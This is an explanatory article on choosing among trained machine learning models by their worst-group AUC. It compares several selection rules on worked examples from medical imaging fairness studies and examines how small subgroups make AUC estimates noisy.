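# Selecting machine learning models by worst-group AUC instead of overall performance

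## How a model is chosen and how its performance for each group is measured

Model selection is the step in machine learning where developers choose one of the many models they have trained. They usually keep the one that performs best across all cases. To select by worst-group AUC, they instead divide the cases into groups, for instance by age or sex, and measure how well each model works within each group using AUC, a number between 0 and 1. They then keep the model whose lowest group AUC is highest. In *MEDFAIR*, a large comparison of fairness techniques in medical imaging, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) reported that this change alone improved results for the worst-served group without a significant loss across all patients.

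### From training to a chosen model

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, built with a public collection of 223,228 images. A hospital using such a program might care about two groups of patients, those up to 60 years old and those over 60. For each image, the program returns a score, and a higher score means that an enlarged heart is more likely. It calculates the score using millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer compares the scores for labelled images with the correct answers and adjusts these numbers to reduce the error. The resulting program is a model.

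Developers must choose several settings before training a model, and they can't work out the best values in advance. These include the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the images. They must also decide when to stop, because a model learns little from too few passes through the images and starts to memorize them after too many. Each combination of settings, seed and stopping point produces a somewhat different candidate model. Zong and colleagues made 20 tuning runs for every technique on every pairing of dataset and patient attribute. For ordinary training, they varied only the learning rate, between 0.001 and 0.00001. They repeated their experiments with three seeds and trained over 7,000 models in all.

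A model may memorize its training images, so its results on them are a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Developers therefore hold some images back. Bissoto and colleagues used 178,684 images for training, 22,263 as a validation set and 22,281 as a test set. Developers usually run every candidate model on the validation set, choose one using a criterion called a selection rule, and only then run the chosen model on the test set. They need the test set because the best of 20 validation results is partly due to luck and tends to overstate how well the model performs. Zong and colleagues also kept all chest X-rays of one patient in the same set. Otherwise a model could do well on a test image because it had been trained on other images of the same patient.

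Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error over all training images, regardless of which group a patient belongs to. If four in five images came from younger patients, errors on those images would dominate the average. A fairness method changes the data, the training or the outputs to improve results for a disadvantaged group. Resampling, for example, presents images from the smaller group more often. Other methods give each group its own output stage, or penalize the network if a second program can infer a patient's age or sex from its internal representation of the image. GroupDRO minimizes the error of the group with the highest error instead of the average error. Many of these methods add their own settings, such as the strength of a penalty, so developers still have to choose among candidate models and may have more of them.

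### AUC, overall and by group

The simplest measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, but it misleads when a condition is uncommon. In the patient groups that Bissoto and colleagues could form from the records, 10% to 24% of images showed an enlarged heart, so a program that called every heart normal would be right 76% to 90% of the time, depending on the group. Their model was right for 87% of the test images but caught only 47% of the enlarged hearts.

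AUC is the probability that a random patient with the condition (a positive case) has a higher score than a random patient without it (a negative case), with ties counting half. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) gives this definition and credits Bamber (1975) and Hanley and McNeil (1982) with linking it to the area under the ROC curve, which gives AUC its name. The ROC curve plots the share of positives above a cutoff against the share of negatives above it, as the cutoff moves from high to low. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

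Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*, give two advantages of AUC. It doesn't require choosing a cutoff first, and its value doesn't depend on how common the condition is. The first advantage comes with a drawback. Baranovski shows that AUC gives equal weight to acting on the top 10% of scores, the top 20%, and so on, whether or not any hospital would use those cutoffs.

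With only six patients, the calculation can be done by hand. The scores below come from a worked example in Sudjianto and Liu (2025), *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, with their two clusters of cases used here as the two age groups.

| Patient | Group | Enlarged heart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 60 | yes | 0.9 |
| B | up to 60 | yes | 0.8 |
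| C | up to 60 | no | 0.4 |
| D | over 60 | yes | 0.6 |
| E | over 60 | no | 0.7 |
| F | over 60 | no | 0.3 |

The three positives (A, B and D) and three negatives (C, E and F) make nine positive-negative pairs. A and B outscore all three negatives, which gives six correct pairs. D outscores C and F but not E, which gives two more. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. If D had scored 0.7, it would have tied with E, that pair would have counted as half, and the AUC would have been 8.5/9.

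That figure is the overall AUC, because it pools everyone. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes a subgroup AUC as the probability that the model correctly ranks two patients from the same group, one positive and one negative. The younger group has two such pairs (A with C, B with C), both ranked correctly, so its AUC is 1.0. The older group also has two (D with E, D with F), but only one is ranked correctly, so its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance even though the overall AUC is 0.89. The worst-group AUC is the lowest subgroup AUC, here 0.5. The AUC gap is the highest subgroup AUC minus the lowest, here also 0.5.

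A worst-group AUC is hard to interpret without knowing how the groups were defined. On the test set of Bissoto and colleagues, the model had an overall AUC of 0.86. Its AUC was 0.88 for patients up to 60 and 0.83 for those over 60, so the worst-group AUC by age was 0.83 and the gap was 0.05. The AUCs for the two sexes were 0.86 and 0.85. Groups can also be defined by how the image was taken. The model's AUC was 0.90 on images taken from back to front and 0.85 on images taken from front to back, a view that magnifies the heart. When the researchers used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 clusters, the lowest AUC in any cluster was 0.67.

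*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared groups for 117 chest X-ray models and found statistically significant AUC differences most often by age (101 models), followed by insurance (65), race (40) and sex (28). Such gaps can arise because one group has fewer training images, more labeling errors or a diagnosis that is harder to make, among other reasons. Fong and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the recorded information predicts the outcome perfectly for the majority and not at all for the minority. No algorithm can help the minority in that case, so no selection rule can either.

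There are two common ways to judge which of two models is fairer from their subgroup AUCs. Under equal performance across groups, often called group fairness, the fairer model has the smaller AUC gap. Under max-min fairness, it has the higher worst-group AUC. A model with subgroup AUCs of 0.88 and 0.83 is therefore fairer than one with 0.82 and 0.81 under max-min fairness, but less fair under group fairness.

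Candidate models often have nearly the same overall AUC. Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio ...*, tuned twelve algorithms to detect high blood pressure in a Chilean health survey. They used cross-validation, in which each of several slices of the data serves in turn as the validation set. The AUCs ranged from 0.865 to 0.877, a spread about as large as the variation from one slice to the next, and the researchers declined to name a best algorithm. Models with similar AUCs can still differ in other ways. One of the twelve, with an AUC of 0.871, produced probabilities about 25% less accurate than those of the leaders on a standard error measure.

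### Why overall AUC is not an average of subgroup AUCs

In the X-ray example the overall value of 0.86 lies between 0.83 and 0.88, which invites the thought that it is some average of the two. It is not, because pooling brings in pairs that belong to neither group: an older patient with an enlarged heart and a younger patient without one, or the reverse. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, gave the exact relation. Let P(a) be group a's share of all positives, N(b) group b's share of all negatives, and AUC(a, b) the probability that a positive from a outscores a negative from b. Then

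overall AUC = sum over all a and b of P(a) × N(b) × AUC(a, b).

Sudjianto and Liu's proof only sorts the pairs by group. Every positive-negative pair falls into exactly one combination of a and b, and P(a) × N(b) is the fraction of pairs in that combination. AUC(a, b) is a subgroup AUC when a and b are the same group and a cross-group value otherwise. For the six patients, the sum is 2/9 × 1 (younger positives, younger negatives) + 4/9 × 1 (younger, older) + 1/9 × 1 (older, younger) + 2/9 × 0.5 (older, older), which is again 8/9. Cross-group pairs make up 5/9 of the weight, and all of them happen to be ranked correctly.

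Cross-group pairs can also lower the overall AUC. Suppose that each age group supplies half of the positives and half of the negatives, so that all four weights are 1/4, and that the model has an AUC of 0.90 within each group but gives higher scores to older patients, both positive and negative. An older positive might then outscore a younger negative with probability 0.99, and a younger positive might outscore an older negative with probability only 0.57. The overall AUC is (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.99 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.84, which is below both subgroup AUCs. If the two groups' scores differ only by a constant offset, subtracting it from the older patients' scores raises the overall AUC to 0.90 and leaves both subgroup AUCs unchanged.

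Subgroup AUC does not count ranking errors between people in different groups, so selecting a model by it can overlook them. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The model's subgroup AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so by that measure it served white defendants worse. Yet the probability that it rated a Black defendant who did not reoffend as lower risk than a white defendant who committed a violent offense was 0.604, compared with 0.813 when the races were swapped. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Subgroup AUCs were 0.781 for Hispanic or Latino people and 0.777 for others, but the values were 0.710 and 0.785 on a measure that also counts pairs across groups.

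The overall AUC can also be higher than the AUC of every subgroup. In the Chilean survey, the overall AUC on held-out participants was 0.890, but within the three age bands it was only 0.742 to 0.760. High blood pressure becomes more common with age, so a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old are easy to rank by risk, and pooling the age bands adds many such pairs. Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues rightly warn against reading the lower figures as a defect of the model, since age is a real predictor of high blood pressure.

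The excess is harder to justify where group membership has no medical bearing on the outcome. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) tested a breast cancer model on 11,593 US exams, of which 102 showed cancer, and 1,880 UK exams, of which 590 did. The UK collection deliberately included a high proportion of cancers, and the model had learned to score UK images higher. By the formula, 77% of all pairs consist of a UK exam with cancer and a US exam without, and only 22% consist of two exams from the same country. The reported AUCs imply that the model scored the UK exam higher in between 97% and 99% of those UK-US pairs. The researchers then trained two more models. For one they drew cancers and non-cancers equally from both countries, and for the other they also dropped diagnostic exams (follow-up exams rather than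 routine screening).

| Model | Both countries pooled | US exams | UK exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Balanced by country | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

A developer who chose among these three models by pooled AUC would have picked the one with the lowest AUC in both countries. The US results are based on 102 cancers and their confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking there is less certain than in the UK, where the original model's interval barely touches those of the other two. Tsue and colleagues chose the stopping point for training that gave the highest average of the two countries' validation AUCs, rather than the highest pooled AUC.

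## The selection rules and the model each one picks

Tsue and colleagues decided when to stop training by averaging two subgroup AUCs. That is one selection rule among many, and developers who apply different rules to the same candidates can end up with different models. Suppose that a developer has trained four candidates, M1 to M4, to detect a disease in two groups of patients, A and B, and has these results on the validation set:

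| Candidate | AUC in group A | AUC in group B | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| M2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| M3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| M4 | 0.80 | 0.795 | 0.79 | 0.795 | 0.005 |

The overall AUCs are assumed values, because the subgroup AUCs don't determine them. In the formulas, AUC(m) is the overall AUC of candidate m, and AUC_g(m) is its AUC within group g.

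### Overall AUC and overall loss

One of the most common rules is to choose the model m with the highest AUC(m). Here that is M1, which has the lowest AUC of the four models in group B.

Many developers instead choose the candidate with the lowest validation loss, where loss is the average error that training minimizes. The two rules can lead to different choices because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the loss also rises when the predicted probabilities are too high or too low, as they were for one of the blood pressure models in the Chilean survey.

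The overall loss is a plain weighted average of the group losses:

overall loss(m) = sum over groups g of (share of patients in g) × loss_g(m).

Like ordinary training, the rule therefore favors the larger group. But it never picks a candidate if another has a loss at least as low in every group and lower in at least one. Every group's share is positive, so the other candidate's overall loss would be lower. Selecting by overall AUC can pick a candidate that is beaten in this way, as the mammography example showed.

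### Worst-group AUC

The formula for selection by worst-group AUC is:

choose m to maximize min over g of AUC_g(m).

The worst-group AUCs of M1 to M4 are 0.74, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.795, so the rule picks M3. Compared with M1, group B gains 0.07 and group A loses 0.06. The rule puts no limit on group A's loss as long as its AUC stays above group B's. A candidate with an AUC of 0.82 for group A and 0.811 for group B would replace M3, although group B would gain only 0.001 and group A would lose 0.04.

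There are compromises between the average and the minimum. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, a study of fairness evaluation in language processing, describe them with the generalized mean. For n groups with results v₁ to vₙ, it is

M_p = ((v₁^p + … + vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The power mean of the subgroup AUCs equals their ordinary average at p = 1 and approaches their minimum as p falls toward minus infinity. A competition on detecting toxic comments used p = −5, which gives extra weight to the groups with the lowest results. In the example, M2 has the highest ordinary average of the two subgroup AUCs (0.845, against 0.835 for M3). M2 still leads at p = −5, by 0.834 to 0.833, but M3 leads at p = −7.

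A rule can be used both to decide when to stop a training run and to decide which run to keep. Zong and colleagues stopped every run when its worst-group AUC on the validation set had not improved for five passes through the data, whichever of their three rules they then used to choose among the runs.

### Minimax Pareto selection

One of those three rules was minimax Pareto selection, from *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020). The paper treats each group's average error, called the group's risk, as a separate quantity to minimize. One model dominates another if its risk is no higher in any group and lower in at least one. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model dominates. Replacing a model on the front can lower one group's risk only by raising another's, so Martinez and colleagues say that such a model does "no unnecessary harm". Their minimax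 Pareto fair model is the one on the front with the lowest worst-group risk.

The method trains new models instead of only choosing from a finished list. It gives each group a weight, trains a model to minimize the weighted sum of the group risks, and measures each group's risk on validation data. It then raises the weights of the groups whose risk is at least as high as the lowest worst-group risk any model has reached so far, and trains again.

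Martinez and colleagues tested the minimax method on clinical notes from intensive care, using it to predict which patients would die. They split patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and outcome. A model trained in the ordinary way was right for 89.5% of patients overall but only 19.0% of those in the worst group. The minimax model was right for 76.2% overall and 72.6% in the worst group. They then adjusted the minimax model's outputs to equalize accuracy across groups. The difference between the best and worst groups shrank from 17.1 to 11.4 percentage points, but accuracy in the worst group did not improve (72.0%).

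Their eight groups would not work with AUC. Each contains only patients who died or only patients who survived, so it has no positive-negative pairs to rank. Zong and colleagues kept the principle but replaced group risks with subgroup AUCs and applied it to a list of trained candidates:

choose m on the Pareto front to maximize min over g of AUC_g(m).

In the example, M3 dominates M4 because 0.86 is above 0.80 and 0.81 is above 0.795. M1, M2 and M3 form the front, and the rule picks M3, the same model that worst-group selection picked.

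The two rules agree because minimax Pareto selection is worst-group selection with a tie-break. Suppose that a candidate X has the highest worst-group AUC but is not on the front. Then some candidate Y dominates X. Y does at least as well as X in every group, so its worst-group AUC is at least as high, and it can't be higher because X already has the maximum. If Y is not on the front either, the same step leads from Y to another candidate. Each step raises the AUC of at least one group and lowers none, so no candidate repeats. Because the list is finite, the steps end at a candidate on the front with the same worst-group AUC as X.

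Restricting the choice to the Pareto front therefore matters only when candidates tie on worst-group AUC. If a fifth candidate had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.81, worst-group selection could not separate it from M3, but minimax Pareto selection would keep M3. Exact ties are rare in large validation sets but likely in very small ones. PAPILA, one of Zong and colleagues' datasets, has 420 images of the back of the eye, and about 15 of them show glaucoma in younger patients. A validation set with a tenth of the images would contain one or two of those 15. With one positive and 16 negatives, the younger group's AUC can take only 17 values unless some scores are equal.

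*MEDFAIR* defines the rule formally as above, but an illustration in its appendix fixes the worst group in advance. It takes the group whose best AUC across all candidates is lower, then selects the front model with the highest AUC for that group. This gives the right answer when the same group is worst in every candidate, as in the example. It gives the wrong answer if we add a candidate M5 with AUCs of 0.80 in group A and 0.89 in group B. The best AUC for B (0.89) is still below the best for A (0.92), so B remains the fixed worst group and the procedure picks M5. But M5's lowest AUC is 0.80, in group A, which is below M3's lowest AUC of 0.81. A program that implements the rule has to find the minimum separately for each candidate.

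### Distance to optimal (DTO)

Distance to optimal, Zong and colleagues' third rule, is a way to balance the groups without letting either decide alone. The developer first builds a "utopia point" from the best AUC that any candidate reaches in each group, here 0.92 for A and 0.81 for B. No single candidate has both. The rule picks the candidate closest to that point. If U_g is the best AUC in group g, and each result is divided by it so that the groups are on the same scale, the rule is

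choose m to minimize √( sum over g of (1 − AUC_g(m) / U_g)² ).

For M2, the two terms are 1 − 0.90/0.92 = 0.022 and 1 − 0.79/0.81 = 0.025, which gives a distance of 0.033. The distances for M3, M1 and M4 are 0.065, 0.086 and 0.132, so DTO picks M2. The model DTO picks is always on the Pareto front, as Han and colleagues point out, because a candidate that dominates another is also closer to the utopia point.

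Unlike with worst-group selection, the model chosen by DTO can change when a candidate that would not be chosen is added to the list. Adding M5 raises the best AUC for group B from 0.81 to 0.89. The distances become 0.111 for M3 and 0.114 for M2, so the choice moves from M2 to M3, even though M5 is further away at 0.130. A fixed utopia point avoids this. *Balancing the Scales* (2024), a paper on fair classification with reinforcement learning, used a perfect score on both axes to choose the stopping point and the best observed values to choose the settings. With a perfect AUC of 1 for both groups as the target, and no rescaling, M2 is only slightly closer than M3, at 0.233 compared with 0.236.

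DTO can also refer to a different calculation. *Balancing out Bias* (2021), an earlier paper by Han, Baldwin and Cohn, uses overall accuracy and fairness as the two axes, with fairness defined as 1 minus the gap between groups. One of its models had an accuracy of 74.5, against a best of 74.9, and a fairness of 81.5, against a best of 92.9. Dividing each score by the best gives 0.995 and 0.877, which is a distance of 0.123 from (1, 1).

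With overall AUC in place of accuracy, this version picks M3 (0.064), ahead of M2 (0.106), M4 (0.112) and M1 (0.176). These axes also put M4 on the Pareto front because it has the smallest gap, even though M3 is better for both groups. A study that reports selection by DTO should therefore state which axes it used.

### The smallest AUC gap

A developer who wants equal performance across groups may choose the candidate with the smallest AUC gap:

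choose m to minimize (max over g of AUC_g(m)) − (min over g of AUC_g(m)).

This rule picks M4, which has a gap of 0.005, even though M3 has a higher AUC in both groups. M4 has a smaller gap only because its AUC in group A is 0.06 lower than M3's. This is levelling down, and the formula doesn't penalize it because it contains only the difference between the groups. A model that scored patients at random would also have almost no gap, with an AUC of about 0.5 in both groups.

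One remedy is to remove dominated candidates first. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) defines its fair model as the one with the smallest gap on the Pareto front, which is M3 in the example. Martinez and colleagues note that with two groups, this model also has the best worst-group result. That is true of a continuous range of models and of a list in which the same group is always worst, but it can fail in a short list. If one candidate has AUCs of 0.85 and 0.80 and another has 0.79 and 0.82, neither dominates the other. The second has the smaller gap (0.03 against 0.05) but the lower worst-group AUC (0.79 against 0.80). Martinez and colleagues point out that the two criteria can also conflict with three or more groups, because a smaller gap may go with higher risk in the worst group.

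Another remedy is to limit the loss in overall performance. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) compares a model's AUC gap and overall AUC with those of a baseline, with a tolerance of 0.02. If M1 is the baseline, M2 passes, since its overall AUC is only 0.01 lower. M3 and M4 fail, with losses of 0.04 and 0.10. Because the limit applies to overall AUC, a small group could lose much more than 0.02 without the model failing. The paper leaves a stricter version, in which no single group may lose more than the tolerance, to future work.

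### The "fairness without harm" procedure

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm From Vision to LVLMs*, a benchmark of image models and large vision-language models (LVLMs), do compare each group separately. Their condition is that a fairness method must not raise the risk of any group above that of an ordinary model:

risk_g(new model) ≤ risk_g(ordinary model) for every group g.

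The condition is too easy to meet if the ordinary model is weak. Tan and colleagues therefore tune ordinary training first and choose the baseline by DTO on the subgroup results. They then sort each fairness method's candidates into four zones. They measure performance by accuracy on most datasets and by AUC on the medical ones.

| Zone | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Choice within the zone |
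|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | gains | gains | smallest gap |
| Sub-optimal | loses | gains | smallest gap |
| Degradation | loses | loses | closest to the baseline |
| Unwanted | gains | loses | none |

These rules pick a model from the optimal zone. If that zone is empty, they use the sub-optimal zone, and if both are empty, they use the degradation zone.

Suppose M1 and M2 come from ordinary training, and M3 and M4 come from one fairness method. DTO makes M2 the baseline. M3 and M4 are both worse than M2 for group A and better for group B, so both are in the sub-optimal zone, where the rule picks the model with the smaller gap, M4. Compared with the baseline, M4 is 0.005 better for group B and 0.10 worse for group A, while M3 is 0.02 better for group B and only 0.04 worse for group A.

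The optimal zone has the same weakness. Candidates with AUCs of (0.91, 0.80) and (0.95, 0.83) both improve on M2 for both groups. The rule would pick the first because its gap is smaller (0.11 versus 0.12), even though the second has a higher AUC for each group. Each candidate's zone depends only on how it compares with the baseline, not with other candidates. Removing dominated candidates before applying the gap rule, or choosing within a zone by worst-group AUC, would fix the problem in both zones.

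### What published studies did

From the same four candidates, overall AUC picks M1, DTO on subgroup AUCs picks M2, worst-group AUC picks M3, and the smallest gap picks M4. Readers of a fairness study need to know which rule the researchers used, but many studies don't state one. Zong and colleagues reviewed 17 papers from 2018 to 2022 that proposed or compared fairness methods.

| Selection rule | Papers |
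|---|---|
| None stated | 5 |
| Report of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy | 3 |
| Best worst-group AUC, accuracy or risk on validation data | 3 |
| Best overall loss or overall AUC on validation data | 2 |
| Best validation loss or DTO | 1 |
| Best weighted average precision on validation data | 1 |
| Unspecified measure on validation data | 1 |
| Best test result for each metric | 1 |

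Zong and colleagues add that researchers who stated no selection rule may still have one in their code. The last row is the most troubling. If a study takes the best test result for each metric separately, its accuracy and fairness figures may come from two different models, and luck on the test set inflates both.

The choice of rule can change which fairness method seems best. Han and colleagues tested four methods for removing bias from text classifiers that predict a person's profession, out of 28, from a short biography. INLP repeatedly removes the parts of a text's internal representation that reveal the author's group. The other three (ADV, DADV and A-ADV) train the classifier against a second network that tries to infer the group. For each method, Han and colleagues used seven different rules to choose a model on validation data, then measured how far each chosen model was from perfect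 accuracy and fairness on test data.

INLP came first when the rule was to select for performance alone, DADV when it was to select for fairness alone, and A-ADV under DTO. ADV came first when the rule was to pick the fairest model whose accuracy was no more than 10 points below the ordinary model's. Results for a single method also varied widely with the rule. INLP's distance, multiplied by 100, was 41.9 when selecting for performance and 70.2 when selecting for fairness. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could have reported any of the four methods as the best.

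Recent papers have not settled on one rule. Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026), in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*, propose a training penalty to reduce differences between demographic groups in skin and eye images. They judge it by the differences in error rates between groups, but they stop training based on validation AUC, without a subgroup criterion. They fix the strength of the penalty at 0.1 for all experiments to test whether it works without tuning. These choices keep the comparison simple but leave open how the ordinary model would have done if they had stopped its training by worst-group AUC.

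Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, also report worst-group accuracy as a main result but don't select by it. They train image classifiers not to rely on backgrounds and other incidental cues, and choose models by the sum of balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) and macro F1 (the average over classes of a score that combines precision and recall). Both measures can be computed without group labels, which suits a method that needs none by default. Worst-group selection would require group labels for the validation data.

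*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, a 2025 paper, includes the worst-served group in its criterion for tuning models that predict whether an emergency patient needs a hospital bed. The researchers tuned for high balanced accuracy overall and a low false negative rate (the share of patients needing admission whom the model misses) in the subgroup where that rate is highest. They focused on false negatives because they judged that wrongly sending a patient home could do more harm than an unnecessary admission. They did not equalize the rates across subgroups because a model can achieve equality by getting worse for the groups it serves well. They kept overall accuracy as a goal because unnecessary admissions crowd the department and harm waiting patients.

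## Theory and simulation: when the rule changes the outcome and when noise defeats it

Among the four example candidates, selecting by overall AUC gives M1 and selecting by worst-group AUC gives M3. With real candidates, the two rules may give the same model. When they disagree, it may be by chance, because developers estimate a small group's AUC from few patients.

### When the two rules pick different models

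Suppose a small group supplies 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Overall AUC is an average over all positive-negative pairs, so pairs within the small group carry 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the weight. Pairs within the larger group carry 81%, and cross-group pairs carry 18%. If the small group's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.70 and nothing else changed, overall AUC would fall by 0.002. A gain of 0.0025 in the larger group's AUC would offset this. Selection by overall loss gives the small group a weight of 10%, its share of the patients.

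The 1% figure somewhat understates the group's influence, since its patients also appear in the cross-group pairs. A model that scores the small group's positives too low will often rank them below the larger group's negatives as well, which lowers the overall AUC.

The two rules pick different models only when the candidate with the highest overall AUC does not also have the highest worst-group AUC. Three candidates with subgroup AUCs of (0.90, 0.80), (0.88, 0.78) and (0.86, 0.76) differ in both groups, but if their overall AUCs follow the same order, both rules pick the first. The largest possible gain in worst-group AUC from switching to worst-group selection is the highest worst-group AUC among the candidates minus that of the model the overall rule picks. For M1 to M4, that is 0.81 − 0.74 = 0.07. If all 20 candidates have worst-group AUCs between 0.78 and 0.79, it is at most 0.01.

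Candidate models can perform quite differently within the same subgroup. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, trained five kinds of model on 39,046 intensive care admissions to predict deaths in hospital. In 67 of 158 patient subgroups, at least two of the five had AUCs more than 0.05 apart. That count probably overstates what a developer would see in a single tuning effort. Five models make ten pairs, and noise tends to inflate the largest of the ten differences. Overall AUCs also ranged from 0.753 to 0.802, and only gradient-boosted trees came within 0.02 of the best model, a random forest. Some of the subgroup differences therefore reflect a model that was worse in general, which would have been visible in overall AUC.

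### The standard error of a subgroup AUC

An AUC measured on a sample of patients differs by chance from the AUC the model would have on an unlimited number of similar patients. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave this formula for an AUC of A, with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives:

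SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ × n₋) ).

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. For a given A, both depend only slightly on how the scores are distributed, so Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

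At an AUC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. For a group with 20 positives and 180 negatives, the formula gives

SE = √( [0.16 + 19 × 0.0267 + 179 × 0.0711] / 3,600 ) = √0.00372 = 0.061.

A 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from 0.68 to 0.92. With 2,000 positives and 18,000 negatives, the standard error is 0.0061 and the interval runs from 0.788 to 0.812. Having a hundred times as many patients makes the standard error ten times smaller, and halving it takes four times as many.

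In the smaller sample, the last term in the brackets contributes 12.7 of the total of 13.4, so it accounts for nearly all of the error. Dividing that term by n₊ × n₋ gives roughly 0.0711 / n₊, which hardly depends on the number of negatives. With 20 positives and a million negatives, the standard error would still be 0.060. For an uncommon disease, a group can therefore have thousands of patients in the validation set and still have an unreliable AUC.

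*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* (2014) compared the approximation with DeLong's formula, a more exact method that uses the actual scores, on forty tests of a program that ranks molecules. The two agreed closely, and differed most in the two tests with the fewest positives (eight and sixteen). Both methods assume that the cases are independent, which is false when a dataset contains several images of one patient. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* found that, on chest X-rays, the AUC gaps that chance alone produces between groups were about 15% larger when the researchers resampled whole patients than when they treated each image as independent.

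### The lowest group and the best candidate

Worst-group selection takes a minimum over groups and then a maximum over candidates, and each step turns random error into a systematic one.

The lowest measured group AUC is biased low, because some group will look worst by chance even if a model serves every group equally well. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, give the average gap between the lowest measured result and the true one when all groups have the same true result and independent errors of the same size. The gap is 0.56 standard errors for two groups, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.16 for five. If five groups each have a true AUC of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.061, the lowest measured AUC will average 0.73.

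In results from Octadion and colleagues, almost all of an apparent failure came from taking the minimum of noisy figures. They study coverage, the share of cases in which a set of predicted labels includes the correct one, and they aimed for 0.90 in each of four groups. On a dataset of bird photographs, the lowest group averaged 0.866. They then simulated a procedure that was exactly valid for every group, with the same number of cases, and its lowest group averaged 0.870.

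This bias can change which candidate is selected because it is larger for candidates that perform similarly across groups. Suppose that candidate X has a true AUC of 0.80 in all five groups, while candidate Y has 0.95 in four groups and 0.77 in the fifth, so X is better for its worst-served group. With 20 positives and 180 negatives per group, X's measured worst-group AUC averages 0.73. Y's averages 0.77, because the same group is nearly always lowest and taking the minimum therefore adds little bias. A developer would pick Y more often than not. With a hundred times as many patients, X averages 0.79 and would be chosen instead.

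The AUC gap has the opposite bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity between groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest results, are too large on average, especially when some groups are small. In one hospital's chest X-rays, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* found a median AUC gap between race groups of 0.060. Chance alone would have produced a gap of 0.046, and the gap was not statistically significant for any of the 117 models. A developer who chose the one with the smallest race gap would mostly have been selecting on noise.

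Taking the maximum over candidates instead biases the estimate upward. Suppose that 20 candidates all have a true worst-group AUC of 0.80 in the same group, each estimated with a standard error of 0.061. If their errors were independent, the highest estimate would average 0.91, which is 1.87 standard errors above the truth. But the candidates share their validation patients, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the highest estimate would average 0.85, still 0.05 too high.

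Measuring the chosen model again on a test set corrects an inflated figure, but selection still does harm if a model that scored well by chance displaced a better one. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that a selection criterion's variance matters at least as much as its bias, because a search can exploit the noise. This counts against worst-group AUC in small samples, even where it is the right target. Overall AUC measures the wrong quantity for the small group, but it is far less noisy.

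How often this happens depends on the data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that picking the settings with the best validation result usually does little harm, but in about 10% of cases the chosen settings did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried. Those figures are for overall error, and small groups make the problem worse. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes datasets whose minority groups had two samples each. A long search could find a model that classified both correctly by chance, and the selection rule would then favor that model.

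### Comparing two candidates on the same patients

The standard errors of two candidates overstate the uncertainty about which one is better. If the validation set happens to contain unusually difficult patients, both candidates score lower, and the difference between them changes less than either score. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. With standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and a correlation r between the two estimates, that is

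SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ ).

Hanley and McNeil devoted a follow-up paper to this correction, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983).

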